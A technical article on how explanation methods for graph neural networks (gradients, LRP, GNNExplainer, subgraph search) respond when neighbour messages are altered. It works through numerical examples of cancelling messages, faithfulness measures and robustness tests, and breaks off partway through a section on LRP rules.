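# How explanations of graph neural networks respond when messages from neighbouring nodes are altered

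## How graph neural networks pass messages and how their predictions are explained

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, such as atoms and bonds in a molecule, people and friendships, or papers and citations. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In Cora, a citation network used as a standard test case, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers, the 1,433 features record which words a paper contains, and the GNN predicts which of seven research areas each paper belongs to. Other GNNs predict a property of the whole graph, such as the solubility of a molecule.

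A GNN merges information from many nodes before making a prediction, so it is hard to tell which neighbours influenced its prediction. Explanation methods try to identify those neighbours. One way to test such a method is to alter the vectors that nodes send each other and see whether the explanation changes. Whether it should change depends on how the alteration affected the network's computation, and judging that requires some knowledge of the arithmetic.

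### One layer of message passing

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier graph models fit one common scheme, in which nodes repeatedly send vectors to their neighbours. A layer of such a network works in three steps. For a node $i$ with neighbours $j$, in layer $l$:

$$m_{ji}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}\big(h_j^{(l-1)}, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

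$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{m_{ji}^{(l)} : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(a_i^{(l)}, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector that currently represents node $i$. Before the first layer, it contains the node's features. The first line produces the message, which is the vector that $j$ sends to $i$. In the simplest models, this is $j$'s own vector. The second line aggregates the incoming messages by taking their sum, mean, maximum or weighted sum. The third line updates the node's vector by combining it with the aggregated one, usually through learned weights and a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

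After $L$ layers, a node's vector depends on everything up to $L$ edges away. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) calls this region, with the paths that messages take through it, the node's computation graph, and notes that it contains all the information behind the node's prediction. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a prediction about a whole graph, the network pools the vectors of all nodes before computing the logits.

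In a graph of three papers, paper $v$ has citation links to $u$ and $w$, and a one-layer model classifies $v$ as biology or astronomy. Each paper has two features, a count of biology words and a count of astronomy words. These are $(1,1)$ for $v$, $(3,0)$ for $u$ and $(0,1)$ for $w$. Each neighbour sends its feature vector as a message, and the two messages sum to $(3,1)$. The update adds $v$'s own vector to give $(4,2)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The first number is the logit for biology and the second is the logit for astronomy. Biology therefore leads by 2, which softmax converts to a probability of 88%.

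The class direction in this example is $(1,-1)$, so each message adds its first number minus its second to biology's lead. The message from $u$ adds 3, the message from $w$ subtracts 1, and $v$'s own features add nothing.

### How GCN, GIN and GAT weight the messages

In the example, every message has full weight. Many networks weight messages differently, and the weights affect what happens when a message changes or an edge disappears.

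The graph convolutional network (GCN) in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) scales each message by the number of connections at both ends. Every node gets an extra edge to itself, and a message from $j$ to $i$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is the number of edges at a node, including the extra one. For the three papers, $d$ is 3 at $v$ and 2 at the others, so each neighbour's message has the weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, and $v$'s own vector has the weight 1/3. A neighbour with hundreds of links would have a much smaller weight. Deleting the link between $v$ and $w$ raises the weight of $u$'s message to 0.5, although $u$ itself hasn't changed, so silencing a message and deleting its edge can have different effects.

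The graph isomorphism network (GIN) uses a plain sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{j} h_j^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

MLP stands for a small ordinary neural network and $\epsilon$ for a number that sets how much the node's own vector counts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, chose the sum because it preserves the most information. Two identical neighbours and four identical neighbours have the same mean and the same maximum, but different sums. *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026), a paper on sorting graphs into groups, still builds on this rule. The plain sum is also useful for studying explanations because removing one message doesn't change the weights of the others in the same layer.

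Graph attention networks (GATs), which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced, learn the weights from the node vectors themselves. A small network computes a score $e_{ij}$ from the vectors of both nodes, and softmax converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all neighbours and the node itself, so the weights always add up to one. If the scores are 2 for $u$, 1 for $v$ itself and 0 for $w$, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change in its features then lowers $u$'s score to 0, the weight of $w$ rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Altering one neighbour therefore changes how much all the others contribute.

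### Four families of explanation method

Most explanation methods, or explainers, take a trained network and explain one prediction at a time without changing the network. Some return attributions, which are scores for edges, nodes or features. Others return an explanatory subgraph, a small set of nodes and edges. Keeping only the highest-scoring edges or nodes turns attributions into a subgraph. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) classifies subgraph search as one of the methods that perturb the input, whereas *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate category. Both papers also list surrogate methods, which fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour near one input.

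Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as part of the input changes slightly. To score an edge, one treats it as a weight equal to 1 and takes the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. In the three-paper example, the derivative of biology's lead is 3 for the edge from $u$ and −1 for the edge from $w$. Some methods keep the sign of the derivative and others only its size. The approach takes little compute, but Kakkad and colleagues object that sensitivity differs from importance, because where the output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for an input that the prediction depends on.

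Decomposition methods divide the output among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes backwards through the network and splits each unit's score among the units that fed it, ideally keeping the total the same in every layer. For the three papers this gives 3, −1 and 0, which add up to the lead of 2. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, compared gradient methods with LRP on a toy problem in which sick people infect their contacts. To explain why a healthy person became infected, a gradient method assigned high relevance to that person's own state, because someone sicker at the start would have been sicker at the end. LRP gave positive scores to the sick contact and the connection, and a negative score to the person's initial health, which is closer to how a human would explain the infection. LRP also gave no relevance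 to a further node because the network aggregated by maximum, which passes on only the largest input. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, extended LRP to score walks, which are sequences of edges through successive layers. Scoring walks is useful because a GNN uses the same edge once in every layer, possibly for different purposes.

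Mask-learning methods attach a number between 0 and 1 to each edge and adjust these numbers until the weakened graph still yields the original prediction. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, does this afresh for each prediction by minimising

$$-\log P\big(Y=y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

where $y$ is the predicted class, $A$ the table of edges, $X$ the node features and $\sigma(M)$ the mask. Extra penalties keep the mask small and push its entries towards 0 or 1. PGExplainer, which *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) analyses alongside it, treats the choice of each edge as independent of the rest and trains a second network to make those choices. In either case the highest-valued edges become the explanation. In the example, a learned mask would tend to drop the edge from $w$, because biology's probability rises from 88% to 95% without it.

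Search methods try out candidate subgraphs and keep the best. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which starts from the full graph, prunes nodes step by step and explores more often the pruning paths that have scored well so far. It scores each candidate by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory that here means the average difference the candidate's presence makes to the prediction across many combinations of surrounding nodes. Because computing the full average takes too long, SubgraphX samples combinations, and only from nodes close enough for their messages to reach the candidate. Its explanations are always connected subgraphs, which edge masks do not guarantee. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead enumerates all small connected subgraphs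 without cycles around a node and runs the network on each.

No family of explanation methods has clearly performed best. He, Rafiey and colleagues describe the comparisons as mixed, but report that plain gradients are a consistently strong baseline and that GINs are markedly harder to explain than GCNs. They also prove that, for a linear GNN, gradients and edge removal give the same answer when each layer's copy of an edge is scored separately. The methods can disagree only when the networks are more complicated or the rules for turning scores into a subgraph differ.

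### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, whether or not it looks right to a human. Test graphs often contain a planted pattern, such as a small house-shaped group of nodes, that determines the correct label, and researchers check whether the explainer finds it. But *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the network may have learned to use a variant of the pattern, or something that merely occurs alongside it. In that case, an explainer that returns the planted pattern would look correct but be unfaithful.

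Most measures of faithfulness run the network again on part of the graph. Liu and colleagues compare the class probabilities $y$ on the full graph with the probabilities $y'$ on the explanatory subgraph, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far two distributions differ:

$$\nu = -\big(\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,y') + \mathrm{KL}(y'\,\|\,y)\big)$$

A perfect match scores 0. In the example, keeping $v$ and $u$ scores about −0.07, while keeping $v$ and $w$ scores about −1.84 and changes the prediction to astronomy. Other measures test separately whether the selected part is enough to reproduce the prediction (sufficiency) and whether removing it changes the prediction (necessity). *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines the two in a harmonic mean, so a very low value on either makes the result low.

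All these tests can mislead because a graph with pieces removed may be unlike anything in the training data. A drop in probability may then reflect the strangeness of the graph more than the importance of the missing piece. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that the problem is worse for graphs than for images, because greying out a pixel hardly changes a picture, while removing an atom from a molecule produces a different molecule or an impossible one. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) therefore uses these scores only to compare explainers under the same procedure, which seems appropriate.

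### Measuring how far an explanation has moved

To ask whether an explanation changed, one needs a number for the difference between two explanations. For two sets of edges $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard distance is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. If two explanations have four edges each and share three, they contain five distinct edges in total, so the distance is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$.

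Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ edges with the highest attribution scores that remain in the top $k$ after the change, here 3/4. A Jaccard distance of 0.4 and an overlap of 75% describe the same event, so they should not count as separate findings.

Both measures discard the scores themselves. If the edges in fourth and fifth place are almost tied, a tiny change in score can swap them and reduce the overlap by a quarter at $k=4$. Large changes have no effect as long as the same four edges stay on top. Some overlap is also expected by chance, since two random picks of four edges out of ten overlap by 40% on average. Mask-learning methods that start from random values can return different explanations for the same graph. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) measures this separately, as consistency, by comparing two runs on an unchanged graph. Without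 that baseline, one can mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the altered messages.

### Robustness and the sanity check

Explanation robustness is how little an explanation changes in response to changes that don't affect how the network produces its prediction. Robustness alone is easy to achieve, because an explainer that always returned the same edges would be perfectly robust, even though its explanations would be useless because they wouldn't depend on what the network did.

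The sanity check guards against this by requiring the explanation to change when the model changes. The idea comes from work on images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. The paper illustrates the idea with the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights must give a new explanation. The explanations from some popular methods barely changed, including those from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

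Liu and colleagues apply the sanity check to graphs and stress that passing it does not prove an explanation faithful. Failing it may not be strong evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks built to control for that dependence.

Robustness is hard to test because someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* alters a graph's edges, keeps the cases in which the predicted class stays the same, and measures how much the new explanation overlaps with the original. This assumes that the explanation should stay the same whenever the predicted class does. Liu and colleagues give a stricter definition, in which the change must be irrelevant to the mechanism behind the prediction.

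The three papers show how much these conditions can differ. If $u$'s features change from $(3,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and $w$'s from $(0,1)$ to $(3,1)$, the messages still add up to $(3,1)$, and the class, logits and probabilities stay the same. However, biology's lead now comes entirely from $w$ rather than $u$. An explainer that switches from $u$ to $w$ is therefore correct, but a test based only on the prediction would classify it as unstable.

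A prediction can stay the same even when the computation behind it changes, so one has to check the messages and what each contributed to the score before calling a changed explanation an error. This applies even to Liu and colleagues' illustration of a lack of robustness, in which they rotate two messages that cancel each other out.

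## Rotating two messages that cancel out

Liu and colleagues consider a one-layer network that classifies a node $v_i$ from the messages of four neighbours. Messages 1 and 2 together point towards the predicted class. Messages 3 and 4 are exact opposites, $h_3=-h_4$, so they add nothing to the sum. Liu and colleagues rotate these two messages while keeping them opposite. The sum and the prediction stay the same, but a gradient-based explanation that used to leave out neighbour 3 now includes it. They take this as evidence that such explanations are not robust. Their argument is geometric and contains no numbers, but a numerical example can show what the gradient is responding to.

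### The gradient for each edge

To score the edge from neighbour $j$, one gives it a mask value $M_{ij}$, which is 1 when the edge is fully present. The logit for class $k$ is then

$$z_k = \sum_j M_{ij}\, h_j^\top \theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ holds the network's weights for that class. The score is the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted class $y$ changes with the mask value. Because $\log P_y = z_y - \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, this rate is

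$$\frac{\partial \log P_y}{\partial M_{ij}} = h_j^\top \Big(\theta_y - \sum_k P_k\,\theta_k\Big)$$

The vector in brackets is the class direction, which is the predicted class's weights minus the probability-weighted mean of all the classes' weights. With two classes, it simplifies to $(1-P_y)(\theta_y-\theta_{\text{other}})$. A long message that points along the class direction gets a high positive score, one that points against it gets a negative score, and one at a right angle to it gets zero.

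Suppose there are two classes. The predicted class has weights $(1,0)$ and the other has weights $(0,0)$, so the second number in a message doesn't affect the prediction. The four messages are $(1,0.5)$, $(0.8,-0.5)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. They add up to $(1.8,0)$, which gives the predicted class a logit of 1.8 and a probability of 0.858. The class direction is $(0.142,0)$, so edges 1 and 2 score 0.142 and 0.113, and edges 3 and 4 score zero.

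Rotating messages 3 and 4 by 60 degrees makes them $(1.732,1)$ and $(-1.732,-1)$. The sum is still $(1.8,0)$, so the probabilities, the class direction and the scores of edges 1 and 2 stay the same. Edges 3 and 4 now score 0.246 and −0.246, the largest scores in magnitude.

| Neighbour | Message before | Message after | Score before | Score after | Probability without this neighbour, before | Probability without this neighbour, after |
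|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.5) | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (1.732, 1) | 0 | 0.246 | 0.858 | 0.517 |
| 4 | (0, −2) | (−1.732, −1) | 0 | −0.246 | 0.858 | 0.972 |

An explainer that selects the two edges with the largest absolute gradients switches from neighbours 1 and 2 to neighbours 3 and 4. The Jaccard distance between the two explanations is 1, the maximum. If the explainer instead selects the two edges with the highest signed gradients, it switches to neighbours 1 and 3, and the distance is 0.67. The change begins once the messages have turned by about 24 degrees, when message 3 contributes as much as message 2. After the full rotation, message 3 points slightly less directly at the predicted class than message 1 does, and it scores higher only because it is longer.

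Liu and colleagues' Equation 10 keeps only the predicted class's term of the gradient, $(1-P_y)\,h_j^\top\theta_y$, and drops the terms for the other classes. In the example this makes no difference, because the other class's weights are zero. If they were $(0,1)$ instead, messages 3 and 4 would still be at right angles to $\theta_y$ before the rotation, so Equation 10 would still give them zero. But message 3 would add 2 to the other class's logit, and message 4 would subtract 2. The full gradient would be −0.284 for edge 3 and 0.284 for edge 4, against 0.071 and 0.184 for edges 1 and 2, so a ranking by absolute value would select the cancelling pair even before the rotation. Liu and colleagues' statement that gradient-based methods will never select neighbours 3 and 4 before the rotation therefore needs a stronger condition, that the two messages are at right angles to the class direction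 and not just to $\theta_y$.

The example also depends on how the network aggregates messages. Opposite messages cancel in a sum or a mean, but not in a maximum. If the network took the largest value in each position, the rotation would change the prediction, raising the logit from 1 to 1.732 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.850.

Exact opposites should also be uncommon in real networks of the kind Liu and colleagues study. Word counts are never negative, and neither are the vectors that a GCN's second layer receives after ReLU, so two such messages cannot be opposites unless both are zero. Their contributions to the score can still cancel. For example, if the class direction lies along $(1,-1)$, the messages $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ contribute equal and opposite amounts.

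### Removing one neighbour and removing both

Before the rotation, removing neighbour 3 has no effect. After it, removing neighbour 3 alone lowers the probability from 0.858 to 0.517, which is close to chance, while removing neighbour 1 alone lowers it only to 0.690. The high score of edge 3 therefore reflects a real dependence that didn't exist before the rotation. Edge 4 has a negative score because its message lowers the probability, which rises to 0.972 without it.

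Removing neighbours 3 and 4 together does not change the logit, either before or after the rotation. The signed scores are consistent with this. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that if the scores are derivatives of the logit, removing any number of edges from one layer of a linear GNN changes the logit by exactly the sum of their scores. Here the derivatives are 1, 0.8, 1.732 and −1.732, and the last two, for neighbours 3 and 4, add up to zero. The gradient method that Liu and colleagues criticise keeps only the size of each score, so it loses the signs that show the pair cancels.

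The size ranking then returns neighbours 3 and 4 as the explanatory subgraph. Because their messages sum to zero, these two neighbours give a probability of 0.5 on their own, and removing both makes no difference to the prediction. This is a bad explanation of why the network was 86% confident, and Liu and colleagues are right to object to it.

Other gradient methods behave differently. Liu and colleagues cite Baldassarre and Azizpour for the gradient approach, but the sensitivity analysis in that paper takes the squared gradient with respect to the input features, not an edge mask. In a one-layer linear network, that gradient is the class direction for every neighbour. All four neighbours score 0.020 before and after the rotation, so the method is perfectly robust in this example but can't tell the neighbours apart.

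### Whether the changed scores are an error

Liu and colleagues object to any change in the explanation, not just to the choice of neighbours 3 and 4. They argue that the rotation is irrelevant to how $h_1+h_2$ leads to the prediction. Their conclusion follows if one accepts that messages 1 and 2 produce the prediction. The other two messages cancel each other both before and after the rotation, so the aggregated vector stays the same.

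But the network adds all four messages without treating messages 1 and 2 as a unit, and after the rotation the messages can be grouped in more than one way. In one grouping, neighbour 4 cancels neighbour 3 and leaves neighbours 1 and 2 to support the prediction. In another, neighbour 4, which contributes −1.732, nearly cancels neighbours 1 and 2, which together contribute 1.8, so neighbour 3 supplies almost the whole logit. The first grouping is somewhat better because it is exact and the second is off by 0.068, but such a small difference seems a weak reason to call neighbour 3 irrelevant. The second grouping wasn't available before the rotation, because neighbour 3 contributed nothing then.

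Two axioms for attribution methods also imply that the scores ought to change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require that if an input differs from a reference input in just one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. They also discuss the complementary requirement that a feature on which the output doesn't depend must get zero. One can treat the four mask values as the features. Before the rotation, the output doesn't depend on the mask value of edge 3, so its score has to be zero. After the rotation, take as the reference the same graph with only edge 3 missing. The probabilities are 0.858 and 0.517, so the score can't be zero. No method that satisfies both requirements, with that choice of reference, can return the same scores before and after. (Gradients break the first requirement where the output has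 levelled off, but that doesn't happen in this network.)

A definition that involves neither gradients nor scores gives a similar result, which suggests that the result isn't only due to the axioms suiting gradients. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* defines a prime implicant explanation as a subgraph that guarantees the predicted class whatever other parts of the original graph one adds back, and that contains no smaller subgraph with the same property. The definition is for classifiers of whole graphs, but it also works for the neighbours of one node. Before the rotation, neighbour 1 alone is such an explanation, and so is neighbour 2 alone, because adding other neighbours can't turn the logit negative. After the rotation, neighbour 1 alone no longer guarantees the class, because adding neighbour 4 brings the logit to −0.732 and flips the class. The prime implicant explanations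 are now any two of neighbours 1, 2 and 3 (counting an exact tie between the classes as a loss).

The rotation therefore changed which neighbours are enough to guarantee the prediction, even though the prediction itself stayed the same. Neighbours 1 and 3 now guarantee it just as neighbours 1 and 2 do. Neighbours 3 and 4 do not, so the explanation that the size ranking returns fails under this definition too.

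The disagreement is partly about how to interpret an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a set of selected features can mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it. An attribution is also ambiguous, because readers can take it as a forecast of how the score would change, as a ranking, or as a way to select a set. The paper argues that evaluators can judge faithfulness only after choosing an interpretation, and that they should base this choice on the explanation's purpose.

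They analyse two common measures that correspond to these two claims. Sufficiency here means the drop in probability when only the explanation remains, and comprehensiveness means the drop when the explanation is removed. In the rotated example, these measures give a result that neither side of the argument would expect.

| Explanation | Probability with only these neighbours | Probability without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Match to the full prediction, $\nu$ (0 is perfect) |
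|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours 1 and 2 | 0.858 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.358 | 0 |
| Neighbours 1 and 3 | 0.939 | 0.283 | −0.081 | 0.576 | −0.075 |
| Neighbours 3 and 4 | 0.500 | 0.858 | 0.358 | 0 | −0.645 |

A gradient method that keeps the signs chooses neighbours 1 and 3, which score better than neighbours 1 and 2 on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Neighbours 1 and 2 score better on $\nu$, the measure that Liu and colleagues use, because $\nu$ penalises a subgraph that makes the model more confident than the full graph does, as well as one that makes it less confident. In a model that only adds contributions, sufficiency and comprehensiveness always agree because both favour the set with the largest total. Shanklin and colleagues prove that in general the two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

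In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for the choice between the pair of neighbours 1 and 2 and the pair 1 and 3. It doesn't justify choosing neighbours 3 and 4, which come last on every measure in the table.

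In some cases, the purpose of the explanation can decide which neighbours it should include. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations, but they also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They answer that someone debugging a model may want every influence on the output, including unstable ones, whereas someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that persist across similar inputs. In the four-neighbour example, someone worried about corrupted data needs to know about neighbour 3, since losing that one message would almost erase the prediction. Neighbours 1 and 2 are more useful to someone who wants a short list of neighbours that account for the 0.858.

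Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure instability by dividing the size of the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input. The rotation changes the signed scores by 0.35 in total length and the messages by 2.83, a ratio of 0.12. The ratio can't exceed 0.142 for any rotation that keeps the two messages opposite. The scores therefore change gradually, and the abrupt switch occurs only because the explainer keeps the top two edges and discards the rest. A 60-degree turn is also a large change to a message, even though it has little effect on the prediction.

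It therefore seems best to consider the attribution separately from the subgraph built from it. The change in the signed attribution was correct, because the dependence on individual edges had changed. The error came from ranking by size, which put two cancelling neighbours into one subgraph that was presented as the basis of the prediction.

### Subgraph search as a remedy

Liu and colleagues propose a search method, GNN-MOExp, that uses no gradients and needs only the network's predictions. It looks for subgraphs that do well on two objectives at once. The first is simulatability, which they measure by $\nu$ together with a limit of $C$ nodes on the size of the subgraph. The second is counterfactual relevance, which measures how much the match to the full prediction changes when one removes part of the explanation. If $\tilde G$ is what remains of the explanation $G$ after removing a part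 $\Delta$, then

$$\mu(G,\tilde G) = \frac{\nu(G)-\nu(\tilde G)}{|\Delta|}$$

and the method prefers a large absolute value. Dividing by the size of $\Delta$ favours small removals with large effects.

They chose these objectives after a study in which ten people rated explanations of predictions on Cora. The participants were much more willing to accept an explanation if it reproduced the original prediction well. Among explanations that did, they were even more willing to accept those with high counterfactual relevance.

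The method runs the network on every small connected subgraph without cycles. It then ranks all pairs of an explanation and a reduced version of it, once by $\nu$ and once by the absolute value of $\mu$, and selects the pair with the lowest sum of ranks. On Cora and Citeseer, another citation network, the search took at most three seconds per node on average.

To show that the method withstands the rotation, Liu and colleagues consider subgraphs made up of the target and two neighbours. They argue that $h_1+h_2$ is closer to $\theta_y$ than $h_1+h_3$ or $h_2+h_3$, so the search still selects neighbours 1 and 2. This premise holds for the numbers above, where the cosine similarities to $\theta_y$ are 1, 0.88 and 0.98 respectively. But the search compares predicted probabilities, not closeness to $\theta_y$, which makes the argument for neighbours 1 and 2 simpler. The other two messages add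 up to zero at every rotation, so neighbours 1 and 2 reproduce the full prediction exactly.

Turning message 3 to $(0.8,1.833)$ and message 4 to its opposite makes neighbour 3 contribute 0.8, the same as neighbour 2. Neighbours 1 and 3 then give the same logit of 1.8 and the same perfect $\nu$ as neighbours 1 and 2. Counterfactual relevance can't break the tie, because replacing neighbour 2 with neighbour 3 leaves every probability in the calculation unchanged. An arbitrary rule, such as the order in which the search lists them, then decides which of the two subgraphs ranks higher. The tie occurs at about 24 degrees, the same angle at which the gradient ranking starts to change. A second tie occurs at 30 degrees, where neighbour 3 contributes as much as neighbour 1.

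A more serious problem appears when both objectives are applied, as they are in the method. With at most two neighbours in the explanation, there are 22 pairs to rank. Before the rotation, neighbour 1 has the lowest sum of ranks, either alone or with idle neighbour 3 or 4 (if tied pairs share a rank). Neighbours 1 and 2 together match the prediction better, but removing both changes $\nu$ by only 0.322 per neighbour, compared with 0.543 for removing neighbour 1 alone.

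After the full 60-degree rotation, the complete method, applied to these numbers, changes its explanation and selects neighbour 3 alone, with a rank sum of 11 against 14 for neighbours 1 and 2. Neighbour 3 by itself gives a probability of 0.850, close to the original 0.858, and removing it lowers the probability to 0.5. Liu and colleagues fault gradient methods for including this same neighbour.

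That result depends partly on which reduced explanations are allowed. Liu and colleagues' formal definition allows one that consists of the target node alone, but they also write that dividing by $|\Delta|$ prohibits such extreme cases. If all such cases are excluded, neighbours 1 and 2 tie after the rotation with neighbours 3 and 4, the pair from the size ranking. Before the rotation, the best-scoring pair is still neighbour 1 with either neighbour 3 or 4. The claim that the search returns the same subgraph therefore holds only for simulatability alone, and only where there are no ties.

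### The experiment with an added message

Liu and colleagues also tested robustness on a trained GCN with two layers of 16 units each, using explanations that contained up to four nodes. They linked another node to the target so that one extra message entered the sum in the last layer, rather than rotating a cancelling pair. They recorded the angle between this message and the predicted class's weights $\theta_y$, and measured the Jaccard distance between the sets of nodes in the explanation before and after adding the link.

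When the added message pointed in roughly the same direction as $\theta_y$, the predicted class stayed the same. The class began to change once the message pointed sufficiently against $\theta_y$. Explanations changed more when the class changed, as the sanity check requires.

When the class didn't change, the distance rose as the added message turned away from $\theta_y$, peaked near a right angle, and fell again as the message came to oppose the class. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the new edge enters the explanation near the right angle, while another message tends to cancel an opposed one. They add that a cancelling message may not always exist, and they didn't check the individual messages for one.

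The peak is a problem for their earlier argument. In the four-neighbour example, they call messages at a right angle to $\theta_y$ irrelevant, but in the trained network, messages at that angle disturbed the explanations most. A likely reason, which also affects Equation 10, is that these messages can still raise or lower the logits of the other classes, and so change the probabilities that the search is meant to match. If so, the explanations were responding to a real change, and the experiment doesn't isolate the irrelevant changes that their definition of robustness requires.

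Liu and colleagues report that fewer than two edges of the explanation changed on average when they perturbed the incoming messages. That can still be a large share, because a connected explanation with four nodes and no cycles has only three edges. Replacing just one of its four nodes gives a Jaccard distance of 0.4. When they perturbed the weights of the network's last layer, the explanations stayed close to the original as long as the predicted class did not change.

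Liu and colleagues tested both perturbations only on GNN-MOExp, not on a gradient explainer, so their conclusion that gradient explanations are not robust to rotating incoming messages is based on the constructed example.

Liu and colleagues' main comparison, on nine unaltered graphs, includes a gradient method that ranks edges by the size of their gradients, and its results are consistent with the four-neighbour arithmetic. On eight of the nine graphs, the subgraphs it selected reproduced the original prediction less well than subgraphs grown from randomly weighted edges. On Cora, the average $\nu$ was −0.530 for gradients, −0.196 for random weights and −0.049 for GNN-MOExp. On counterfactual relevance, however, gradients came first on three graphs and second on two. On a network of physics co-authors, they scored 0.534 against 0.206 for GNN-MOExp. Liu and colleagues explain that gradients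 indicate which edges would change a prediction most effectively, and that those edges needn't form a subgraph that preserves it. Cancelling messages would produce this pattern, but so would other causes, such as flat regions where gradients vanish, and the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

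## How decomposition and mask-learning methods treat messages that cancel

The gradient explainer that Liu and colleagues criticise goes wrong when it ranks edges by size, because this puts the two cancelling messages first. Given the same four messages, some other methods give the cancelling pair opposite scores, some hide one of the two, and GNNExplainer drops the neighbour that opposes the prediction as if it had no effect.

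The four neighbours contribute 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 to the logit before the rotation, and 1, 0.8, 1.732 and −1.732 after it. The contributions sum to 1.8 both times.

### Four methods that agree in a one-layer linear network

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Integrated gradients does the same with the average derivative along a straight line from a reference input, here all-zero messages, to the actual input. Occlusion removes one neighbour and measures how much the output falls. The basic form of LRP divides the output among the neighbours in proportion to what each contributed.

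When the output is a plain sum, all four methods return the contributions themselves. He, Rafiey and colleagues start their analysis of GNN explainers from this result, which they credit to earlier work by Ancona and colleagues. Because of it, the rotation changes the results of all four methods by the same amount. If change alone is a fault in gradients, it is also a fault in occlusion, even though occlusion only reruns the network without one neighbour.

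The agreement depends on explaining the logit. For the probability, occlusion after the rotation gives 0.168, 0.127, 0.341 and −0.113, while integrated gradients gives 0.199, 0.159, 0.345 and −0.345. Only the integrated gradients values add up to 0.358, the difference between the predicted probability and 0.5. Occlusion also makes neighbour 4 look less influential than neighbour 3, because the predicted probability is closer to 1 than to 0 and so can rise less than it can fall.

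The methods differ more in trained networks. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares eight explainers on node classification. Integrated gradients scored 0.87 on its measure of edge pertinence, where higher is better, compared with 0.86 for gradient × input, 0.75 for LRP and 0.54 for GNNExplainer. The top two scores may be so close because, in a ReLU network without biases, the gradient with respect to the features is the same all along the line from zero to the input, so averaging it, as integrated gradients does, changes nothing.

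### How LRP divides a score

Write $z_j$ for what input $j$ contributed to a neuron, which is its value times its weight, and $R$ for the neuron's relevance, meaning its share of the output. The basic rule gives input $j$ the share

$$R_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_k z_k}\,R$$

After the rotation, neighbour 3 receives a score of $1.732/1.8 \times 1.8 = 1.732$ and neighbour 4 receives −1.732. Each score is nearly as large in magnitude as the whole logit.

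Several variants of the rule try to avoid large opposing scores. The αβ rule splits the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_j = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_j^+}{\sum_k z_k^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_j^-}{\sum_k z_k^-}\right)R, \qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

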